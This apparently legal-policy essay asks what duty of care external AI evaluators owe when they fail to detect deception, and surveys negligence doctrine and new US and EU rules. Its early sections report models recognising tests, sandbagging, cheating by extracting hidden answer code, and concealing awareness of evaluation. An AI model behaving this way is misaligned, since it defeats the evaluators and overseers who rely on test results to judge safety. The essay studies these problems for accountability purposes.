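# What duty of care external AI evaluators should owe for deception they fail to detect

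## What external evaluators do and what negligence law asks

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests the company's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) or audits its safety practices, and reports the results. Customers, insurers and governments mostly cannot check these models themselves, so they rely on the evaluator's report. Sometimes the report will be wrong, because the model behaved well only during testing or because the developer withheld something. If someone then suffers a loss, whether the evaluator is liable for missing the deception depends largely on whether it owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take care not to harm a particular person or class of persons, and on how much care that duty required.

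### Who the evaluators are

METR, probably the best-known evaluator, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by models, thinks evaluators should charge. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any work where the pay depends on the outcome. It has also left its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

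Large commercial firms have started evaluating models more recently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Governments test models too, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit both with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Government bodies often have some immunity from suit, so the liability argument mostly concerns private evaluators.

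These organizations' access to models varies widely. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. They typically assessed a model once, under a confidential contract with a developer that had volunteered. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, also argues that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's center lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

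Some evaluators have since gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026. A month later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called giving evaluators desks among the developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

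### Testing a model and auditing a developer

Evaluators do two different jobs, and one organization may do both. The first is to test how a model behaves. In June 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a quick test on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, which were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's ability (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

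Better access does not always produce a more reliable result. Later that month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published the numbers and said that it considered none of them robust.

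The second job is to audit the developer by checking whether its safety claims are true and whether it follows its own policies and the law. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models carried a very low risk of sabotage. Auditors sometimes disagree with the company. METR (2026) found that a later Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

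Testers and auditors can be careless in different ways. A tester may choose tasks that a model can recognize as a test, or may overlook cheating. An auditor may accept a document it should have questioned. Anyone judging an evaluator's care has to start with the job it agreed to do, since a firm that agreed only to run coding tasks never agreed to check the developer's incident records.

### A deceptive model and a deceptive developer

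Undetected deception is misbehavior that the model or the developer hid from the evaluator and that the evaluation did not reveal.

With models, the trouble usually starts with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. An aware model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may underperform on purpose to hide an ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. There is experimental evidence that this awareness changes behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 is an old model by now, and the result doesn't show how large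 the effect is in current ones.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals that it suspects a test only if the model writes the suspicion down. Apollo Research notes that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. A transcript without such statements is therefore hard to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being tested far less often than its predecessor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model might have been less aware of the tests or better at keeping its awareness to itself. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's open misbehavior, since this suggested it would probably catch worse, but said it might worry more about a future model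 with fewer visible faults.

A developer can deceive an evaluator by withholding facts or misstating them. It might leave a serious incident out of the file, or describe a monitoring system as covering more than it does. Audits are especially exposed to this because so much of the evidence comes from the company under audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR said of its 2025 review that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game them. A reviewer in that position would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had misled them, though none of this is evidence that it did.

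Redaction is a separate matter from deceiving an evaluator. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Nobody had deceived METR, which had seen all of that evidence and told its readers about the removal.

It matters legally whether the model or its developer deceived the evaluator. A model has no legal personality, so an injured customer cannot sue it and will look to the developer and the evaluator instead. A developer that lied is itself a wrongdoer and an obvious first target. The means of detection also differ. Given enough access, an evaluator can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions and edit its reasoning between runs. These methods can't be used on a developer's executives, but a chief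 executive can sign a statement that the file is complete and face consequences if it is false. Both kinds of deception can occur together, as when a developer knows that its model recognizes the tests and doesn't tell the evaluator.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a developer pays an external evaluator $400,000 for three weeks' work on a new model. The evaluator can query the model and read its written reasoning but cannot inspect its internals. In a few transcripts, the model's output includes remarks that it may be under test. The evaluator notes the remarks, does not follow them up, and issues a clean report, meaning one that states it found no evidence of the misbehavior in question. After release, a customer discovers that the model put faults into the customer's software and hid them, causing a loss of $60 million.

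Apollo Research lists four recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose outputs during evaluations included speculation about being tested. Such remarks are therefore common, and it is debatable whether one counts as a warning sign, meaning a fact that would make a competent evaluator suspect concealment.

### The elements of negligence

Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The person who sues must prove four things, and the claim fails if any one is unproven.

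- **Duty.** The evaluator owed a duty of care to this claimant. The developer has a contract with the evaluator, which makes its position fairly simple. The customer has none and must show some other ground for the duty.
- **Breach.** The evaluator fell below the standard of care, which for professionals is usually that of a reasonably competent member of the profession.
- **Causation.** Proper care would have prevented the loss. In the example, the customer has to show that a follow-up would probably have turned something up, and that somebody would have acted on it in time. If the model would have defeated every check open to the evaluator, the claim fails however sloppy the work was.
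- **Loss.** The claimant suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The $60 million may be purely financial, and courts are more reluctant to award that than compensation for injury or damaged property.

The competing views about evaluators differ mostly over breach. Courts usually assess breach by comparing the defendant with competent colleagues, which requires a profession with settled practices, and AI evaluation has few. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Anthropic said much the same that month about what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it. A court could call expert witnesses, but they might describe quite different practices, all only a year or two old.

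### The Hand formula

There is another way to think about breach, which depends less on custom. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, an American case of 1947, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Care is lacking when

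B < P × L

The rule needs some care in use. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the fair comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the *reduction* in expected loss that it would bring. For an evaluator that reduction is itself a product of several quantities. Let h be the probability that the model is hiding damaging behavior, d the probability that a further check would reveal it, and a the probability that someone would then act in time to prevent the loss. Skipping the check is careless when

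B < h × d × a × L

Suppose following up the model's remarks would have cost $100,000, h was 2%, a was 50%, and the foreseeable loss was $60 million. (These figures are also invented.) If the follow-up had a 30% chance (d) of exposing the hidden behavior, it was worth 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $180,000, and the evaluator should have done it. If d was only 10%, the follow-up was worth $60,000, and omitting it was reasonable. Changing d alone reverses the verdict, so the verdict depends heavily on how well evaluators can detect concealment.

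A court making such a calculation has to use the probabilities and losses that a careful evaluator could have foreseen during those three weeks, which are easy to inflate once the loss has happened. B includes both staff time and the risk of delaying a sound model, since a search for concealment will sometimes raise a false alarm.

### Two candidate duties

Under a reasonable-procedures duty, the evaluator must competently carry out the tests that the profession accepts, but has no separate duty to look for concealment. The evaluator in the example would have to choose suitable tests, run them properly and report the results truthfully. It would have a good defense if other competent evaluators would also have noted the remarks without investigating further.

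An active-search duty is more demanding, because the evaluator must assume that something may be hidden and design its work to look for it. In the example, it might have rerun its tests in settings that resembled ordinary use and compared the results, or asked the developer for a version of the model whose reasoning it could edit. Apollo Research already recommends something close to this as good technique. It says evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects any test run without deeper access. But Apollo is arguing about what access developers should grant, and it takes no position on who should pay when a search fails.

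Both duties govern how the evaluator works and don't require it to find everything, much as a surgeon owes a patient skill but not a cure. An evaluator that searched hard and sensibly but still missed the faults would have satisfied even the active-search duty. Making it pay damages anyway would be strict liability, which is liability for a harm without proof of carelessness.

There is also a technical reason no honest evaluator could make such a promise today. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels, according to how much confidence each can support given the access and work behind it. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The best current practice reaches the lowest. Readers of a clean report may well assume more. Financial auditors call this problem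 the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors have undertaken to do much less.

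## What present law requires of AI evaluators

The American laws on AI evaluators are only months old, and the main duties they impose start in 2028 and 2029. They mostly cover audits of developers rather than tests of models. None of them makes an evaluator liable for failing to detect deception or gives it immunity from an ordinary negligence claim, so they leave liability mostly to the courts.

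### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and that the annual audits begin in January 2028. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

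Under the Act's enrolled text, the auditor checks the developer's compliance only with section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model, and make no materially false or misleading statement about the risk or how it manages it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The Act would not apply to the evaluator in the invented example, because three weeks of testing a model isn't a compliance audit and the $60 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold.

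Where the Act does apply, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of an established rulebook, which includes duties concerning fraud. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase or name a body to set such standards for AI, and the wording supports two readings. If a court borrowed the accountants' rulebook, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer was lying to it, which is a step towards an active-search duty. If the court looked only at what AI auditors usually do, the phrase would amount to a reasonable-procedures duty, and few of those procedures are settled.

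The Act addresses deception by models in its rule on incident reporting. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Sandbagging only on an outside evaluator's test would not fit the definition, because it would not subvert the developer's own controls.

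The reporting duty also belongs only to the developer, and it falls under section 15, which the audit doesn't cover. The auditor deals with these incidents only through the developer's framework, which must describe how the company identifies them and manages the risk of models circumventing oversight. The auditor would check that the company had done what it promised, but has no express duty to find out for itself whether the model is deceiving anyone.

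The Act deals more directly with a developer that deceives its auditor. Its ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so it seems to cover a false statement to an auditor about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer must also give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. There are good security reasons for this, but an auditor that could not keep copies may later struggle to prove it was careful.

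The access right covers "materials", and the Act does not mention access to the model. Anthropic has suggested federal rules that would go further, giving evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes these suggested rules at length.

The auditor's report must contain:

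- a finding on whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations where they apply
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

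The description of the method would probably matter most in a negligence case, since it would show a court what the auditor did and what it did not examine. The signature links a named person to the result, but the Act gives it no further legal effect. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, so customers and insurers can read it and may rely on it.

The penalties for these audit and reporting failures all fall on developers. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. The list of violations includes failing to have an audit done but doesn't cover an audit done badly. The enrolled text contains no penalty on auditors.

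The Act also creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a violation of the Act itself. But section 30 preserves duties and remedies under other law. A customer who could have sued a careless auditor for negligence before the Act can still do so.

### California: registered auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for some of them. Neither requires developers to be audited. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained in a letter opposing SB 813 that California was designing a system for approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit.

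Under the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only a registered auditor may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition would usually exclude a test of what a model can do, but it might well cover a check of whether a developer follows its published safety framework, because another California law already requires large developers to have one.

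Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, they must still use independent and impartial professional judgment, and the people they assign must together have the skills the audit needs. This provision is the closest these statutes come to a general standard of care, and it resembles what a court would ask of any professional. It doesn't mention deception. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can adopt further professional standards, including on competence. It could presumably use that power to require auditors to search for concealment, without new legislation.

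The most useful provision for undetected deception may be the requirement that the auditor's report describe the audit's limitations, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". If the evaluator in the invented example had been doing a covered audit, it would have had to disclose that it could not inspect the model's internals. It would arguably also have had to disclose the model's remarks about being tested, since transcripts from a model that suspects a test are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A reader of the report would then have known about the problem even though the evaluator never investigated it. However, an auditor can only disclose gaps it knows about. The law also requires the auditor to give the report to the developer but does not require anyone to publish it.

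Registration could also give a claimant some evidence. Each auditor must file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency will publish the procedure, except for trade secrets. An auditor that promised a particular check and skipped it would struggle to argue that the check was unnecessary.

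AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they comply with their existing professional standards, which include a duty of "due care". The state's Board of Accountancy would handle complaints against them. An accounting firm and another auditor could therefore do the same AI audit under different rules, and the accounting firm's rules would be far more developed.

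Enforcement against everyone else is fairly light. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring it to the Attorney General, after the agency has given it written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own and has no clause creating or barring private lawsuits.

### What the signed texts left out

Earlier versions of both bills still circulate, and some of the differences matter here. In July 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill prohibited an auditor from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. An auditor fooled by the developer would not have violated that clause, however careless it had been, because it believed what it wrote. The signed law omits the clause. Any violation is now grounds for removal, including a failure to assign competent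 people, and the auditor's honesty is no defense. Being deceived is not itself a violation, so the agency would have to identify something the auditor did wrong.

The 2025 version also required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", with no exception where none existed. The final wording is more realistic. The Business Software Alliance objected at the time that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for conducting audits, which was largely true.

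In 2025, California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) replaced that immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. By June 2026, the bill had dropped both provisions and instead proposed a state commission that would write safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an auditor seeking designation as an "independent verification organization" would have had to be capable of verifying that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. Giving that assurance would have been dangerous for an evaluator, since one hidden behavior could prove it wrong. Amendments in August removed the commission and its standards.

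The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) retains only a designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must write the rules by January 2028, including procedures for suspending an organization. In those procedures, it must consider, among other things, material misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's competence. The word "knowingly" is absent here too. An organization that reported "the model does not sabotage code" would be at more risk of suspension than one that reported "we found no sabotage in these tests", because hidden sabotage would make only the first statement false.

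SB 813 does not establish liability solely for failing to comply with a standard under it. The text does not limit this provision to developers, so an evaluator could rely on it too. SB 813 also makes an audit done to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit claiming that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm.

That second provision covers suits against developers and businesses that use AI, and it sets no rule for how courts should treat auditors. But it could affect auditors indirectly, because it gives companies a reason to have a clean report ready for trial. The Business Software Alliance predicted that companies would get audits defensively. It also complained that the bill did not explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether one applies. It asked the legislature to state that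 the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the signed law contains no such statement.

Legislators seem to have seen audits mainly as evidence about developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that audits create records showing whether companies took reasonable care. It did not discuss what happens when a developer falsifies those records and the auditor doesn't notice.

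### The federal bills

Congress could still replace some of these requirements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

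In July the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to have independent audits and the organizations that verify them to hold a federal license. A regulator could revoke the license for material misrepresentation or loss of independence, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Neither ground fits an honest but careless verifier very well.

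MLex (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about frontier risk, third-party audits or incident reports. That description clearly appears to cover the Illinois audit requirement. Whether it covers California's registry is less clear, because the registry's obligations fall on auditors. On that description, an ordinary negligence claim against an evaluator should still be allowed, because it isn't a new obligation on a developer.

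None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. States may act before Congress does. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with other states following California.

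### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, manufacturers of some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, need approval from a notified body, an organization designated under EU law to check products before they may be sold. Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Legislators evidently expected that someone might sue a notified body. But the article doesn't create a right to sue or set a standard of care; national law determines both. The article also doesn't cover evaluators of frontier models, because general-purpose models don't go through notified bodies.

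Those models come under a different part of the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models unless, for instance, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to take legal action over their testing or published findings if the evaluators behave responsibly. This commitment does not stop a customer who relied on a mistaken report from suing the evaluator.

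The code is the only one of these instruments that deals directly with models deceiving their testers. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimize the risk of deception during evaluations, and the code gives sandbagging as an example. This is close in substance to a duty to search actively for deception, but the developer owes it, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises it. An evaluator would normally take on the same duty only if its contract with the developer imposed it. A court might still treat the code as evidence of what competent testing involves, particularly if most leading developers have signed it.

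### What is left to negligence law

The evaluator in the invented example would fall outside nearly all of these measures. Illinois and California regulate compliance audits, the federal bills are not law, and the European code binds developers. If the customer sued, a court would have to decide the case on the ordinary elements of negligence, with no decisions under the new statutes to guide it. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away, and California's registration rule starts a year after that.

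Once those duties are in force, they could affect a negligence case indirectly. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. California goes further. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, a court presumes a lack of due care if the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. A registered auditor that omitted a known gap in its access from its report might face that presumption. But section 669 applies to death and to injury to persons or property, so a purely financial loss may not qualify. The claimant would also have to show that the legislature wrote AB 1405 to protect people like them, which is far from certain because the law concerns reports that go to the developer.

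The statutes leave the most important questions open, including whether an evaluator owes a duty to anyone other than its client and whether a competent evaluator would have followed up a model's remark about being tested. The Illinois and California laws don't prevent an evaluator from capping its liability to the developer by contract. So far, none of the statutes expressly requires evaluators to search for deception, although a legislature could have written that requirement in one sentence.

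## First view: evaluators should owe only reasonable procedures

The best argument for a reasonable-procedures duty, with no further duty to hunt for concealment, has five premises:

1. An evaluator sells work, not a result.
2. It has limited access to the model and limited time.
3. The developer controls the model and most of the information about it.
4. A court can judge whether an evaluator carried out known procedures properly, but can't easily judge whether an open-ended search went far enough.
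5. Once somebody has exposed a deception, the check that would have caught it looks obvious.

If these claims are all true, a duty beyond reasonable procedures would make evaluators liable for deception they had little chance of detecting, and courts would decide who is liable largely by hindsight.

The first premise is mostly about price. In the invented example, the evaluator charged $400,000 and the customer lost $60 million. If 2% of models hid behavior that damaging, an evaluator that guaranteed its results would expect to pay out $1.2 million per job, three times its fee. This doesn't refute an active-search duty, which isn't a guarantee, but supporters of the narrower duty worry that courts would turn it into one. The fourth premise explains why. Suppose the evaluator had rerun its tests in 50 realistic settings and still missed the sabotage. The customer's expert could say that it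 should have tried 200, or edited the model's reasoning as well. Every search has to stop somewhere, and after a loss, hindsight makes it clear that the search stopped too early. Courts do judge searches in other fields, such as a lawyer's search of land records before a sale, but those records are finite and lawyers mostly agree on which ones to check.

The second and third premises are true of most current evaluations, though an evaluator has some say in both. It can turn down a job, ask for more access, or write in its report that it could not see enough. Limited access is a good excuse only for omitting checks that the evaluator could not have made.

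### Re Kingston Cotton Mill

*Re Kingston Cotton Mill*, an English case of 1896 that auditors have relied on ever since, supports the fifth premise. The Kingston Cotton Mill Company, based in Hull, collapsed in 1894. At the end of each year from 1890 to 1893, its manager had overstated the quantity and value of the cotton and yarn in the mill. This made the company appear profitable when it was losing money, and it paid dividends out of the imaginary profits. The manager seems to have gained nothing from the fraud except keeping his job.

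*The Duties of Auditors*, a July 1896 article in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, reprinted long extracts from the judgments that describe what the auditors did. The mill kept no running record of its stock, which would have been difficult because 20% to 25% of the cotton became waste in spinning and prices changed a lot. Instead, a stock journal listed what was supposedly in the mill at the end of each year, with a summary that the manager signed. The auditors checked that the summary agreed with the detailed accounts in the journal, then copied the total into the balance sheet and marked it "as per manager's certificate".

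They could have caught him. Other books recorded how much cotton the company had bought and how much yarn it had sold, so an auditor could have estimated the weight that should have been left:

closing stock ≈ opening stock + cotton bought − waste − yarn sold

The answer would have been far below the manager's figure. Justice Vaughan Williams, the trial judge, thought the accounts should have made the auditors suspicious, and he ordered them to repay the dividends.

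All three appeal judges voted to reverse his decision. They accepted that the comparison would have exposed the fraud, but held that the auditors had not been careless in omitting it. Stocktaking was not part of an auditor's job, so the auditors had to rely on someone who understood cotton. The manager was competent, everyone who knew him trusted him, and the trial judge himself had not blamed the directors for trusting him. The balance sheet also gave the source of the figure. Nobody had thought to compare the entries that way until suspicion arose. Lord Justice Lindley objected to the idea that an auditor must be suspicious, as distinct from reasonably careful. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor is a "watch-dog" and not a bloodhound, and may assume that the company's trusted employees are honest.

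Both judges attached a condition. Lindley said that the care an auditor must take depends on the circumstances, and that less will do when nothing ought to excite suspicion. Lopes said that an auditor who meets something suspicious must investigate it fully. The auditors escaped because, in the court's view, they had met nothing of the kind. (Supporters of the third view turn this exception into the main rule.)

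A leading London newspaper complained that the decision made auditors mere counting machines. The Hawke's Bay Herald disagreed, arguing that it was unreasonable to make auditors pay for other people's frauds unless the books contained enough to alert an expert accountant. It wanted the law to specify which books a company must keep and to make officers criminally liable for false valuations. A modern supporter of the first view could similarly argue that the law should punish the developer that lied rather than the evaluator.

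A year earlier, however, the Court of Appeal had required auditors to do more than check arithmetic. In *Re London and General Bank*, it held auditors liable for dividends that a bank had improperly paid. Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, notes that the two cases have many similarities but opposite outcomes. Pixley (1901), in *Auditors*, a handbook for the profession, quotes the earlier judgment at length. The court said that an auditor is not an insurer but must take reasonable care to find out whether the books show the company's true position. It said an audit that skipped this would be "worse than an idle farce". Even the narrow duty therefore requires some investigation beyond what the client provides.

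*Kingston* fits an audit of an AI developer fairly well but a test of a model badly. If an engineer with a good record certifies that a monitoring system covers all internal use, an auditor who accepts the certificate and discloses having done so is in much the same position as the auditors in 1896. Those auditors could trust the manager because he had earned their trust over years of service. A new model has no such record, and people commission tests because they don't know how far to trust it.

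### Following what other professionals do

Under *Kingston*, auditors must do what a reasonably competent and careful auditor would do, and a court usually learns what that is by asking other auditors. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Guardian Insurance Company of Canada v. Sharp and Others* (1940) shows how much their testimony can help a defendant. A cashier at an advertising company stole $6,756.41 over more than four years. When a customer unexpectedly paid a written-off debt by check, the cashier left the check out of the books, later deposited it in place of another customer's cash, and kept the cash. The bank deposit slips named people who did not appear in the cash book, so comparing the names might have exposed him, but the auditors had compared only the totals.

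The company's insurer paid $5,000 and then sued the auditors. Several accountants, including a partner at Price Waterhouse, testified that comparing the slips was of little use, because an honest cashier who accepts a $50 check for a $25 debt and gives change will also produce a mismatch. Justice Taschereau concluded that the auditors had done what other auditors did, and that it was not careless to omit a test that was not customary. The auditors had also suggested writing to the company's debtors to confirm what they owed, but the general manager had refused. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument if its client had refused a more realistic test.

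American law goes further for some professions, letting the profession rather than the jury decide what counts as reasonable care. In an ordinary negligence case, custom is only evidence, and a jury may decide that everyone in the trade was careless. Under the customary-care standard, traditionally applied to doctors and lawyers, the jury may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that expert witnesses normally have to establish the custom, and that a respectable minority school of thought can count as a custom. The profession's standard may be stricter or more lenient than the one a jury would set.

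Choi thinks this deference is justified when uncertain science requires practitioners to exercise a lot of judgment, bad outcomes occur even when they are competent, and the service is vital to society despite those outcomes. Jurors who see a dead patient find it too easy to blame the doctor, and without some protection people might stop providing medical care.

Choi asks whether the standard should cover people who build AI models, not people who test them. He thinks the first two conditions hold for now, but that AI services have not yet become essential. He therefore favors strict liability in the short term, which American law once imposed on aviation, and expects courts to move away from it as AI becomes part of ordinary life.

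Evaluators meet the first two conditions at least as well as developers do. Choi calls AI testing an immature science and notes that models often perform worse in real use than tests predicted. Even a competent evaluator will therefore sometimes miss a deception. The third condition is harder to assess. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, which suggests its legislators consider them necessary, but a developer can usually still release a model that no outsider has tested. Choi's main reason for strict liability, that whoever creates a risk should normally bear its costs, applies only weakly to an evaluator because it didn't build the model.

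Deference to auditors has also depended on other controls. Langenbucher (2026) reports in *AI Gatekeepers* that scholars disagree about how liable firms should be when they vouch for a company to outsiders. Those who prefer a negligence standard also rely on governance and public oversight to discipline these firms, and their main example is the auditor, whom the state has long regulated strictly. Most evaluators of frontier models have no comparable regulator. They have reputations to protect, but a failure damages a reputation only if people learn of it, and a successful deception may stay hidden for years.

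### The careless custom

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the standard authority against treating custom as a complete defense. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs in the area did, and they took shelter after hearing the forecast. The owner could point out that most tug companies did not supply receivers.

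Judge Learned Hand, who would write the *Carroll Towing* opinion 15 years later, held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must make the final decision, because some precautions are so plainly necessary that nobody should omit them. A receiver was cheap and worked well if maintained.

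By the same reasoning, if a simple rerun in a more realistic setting often exposed models that were behaving well only for the test, an evaluator that skipped it could not defend itself by showing that every other evaluator skipped it too. Supporters of the first view reply that no check for hidden sabotage is yet as cheap and dependable as a radio. They add that tug owners were never a profession entitled to have its own customs set the standard of care, and that courts should be slower to overrule experts on a technical question.

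### Helling v. Carey

The Washington Supreme Court rejected the medical profession's standard of care in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists about her contact lenses since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, one of them tested the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, a disease that destroys sight gradually and permanently. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease.

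The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal. The state's highest court, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, held that they had been negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and inexpensive, and the damage it could prevent was severe. Justice Utter, concurring, thought the doctors had done nothing blameworthy and would have preferred to call the result strict liability.

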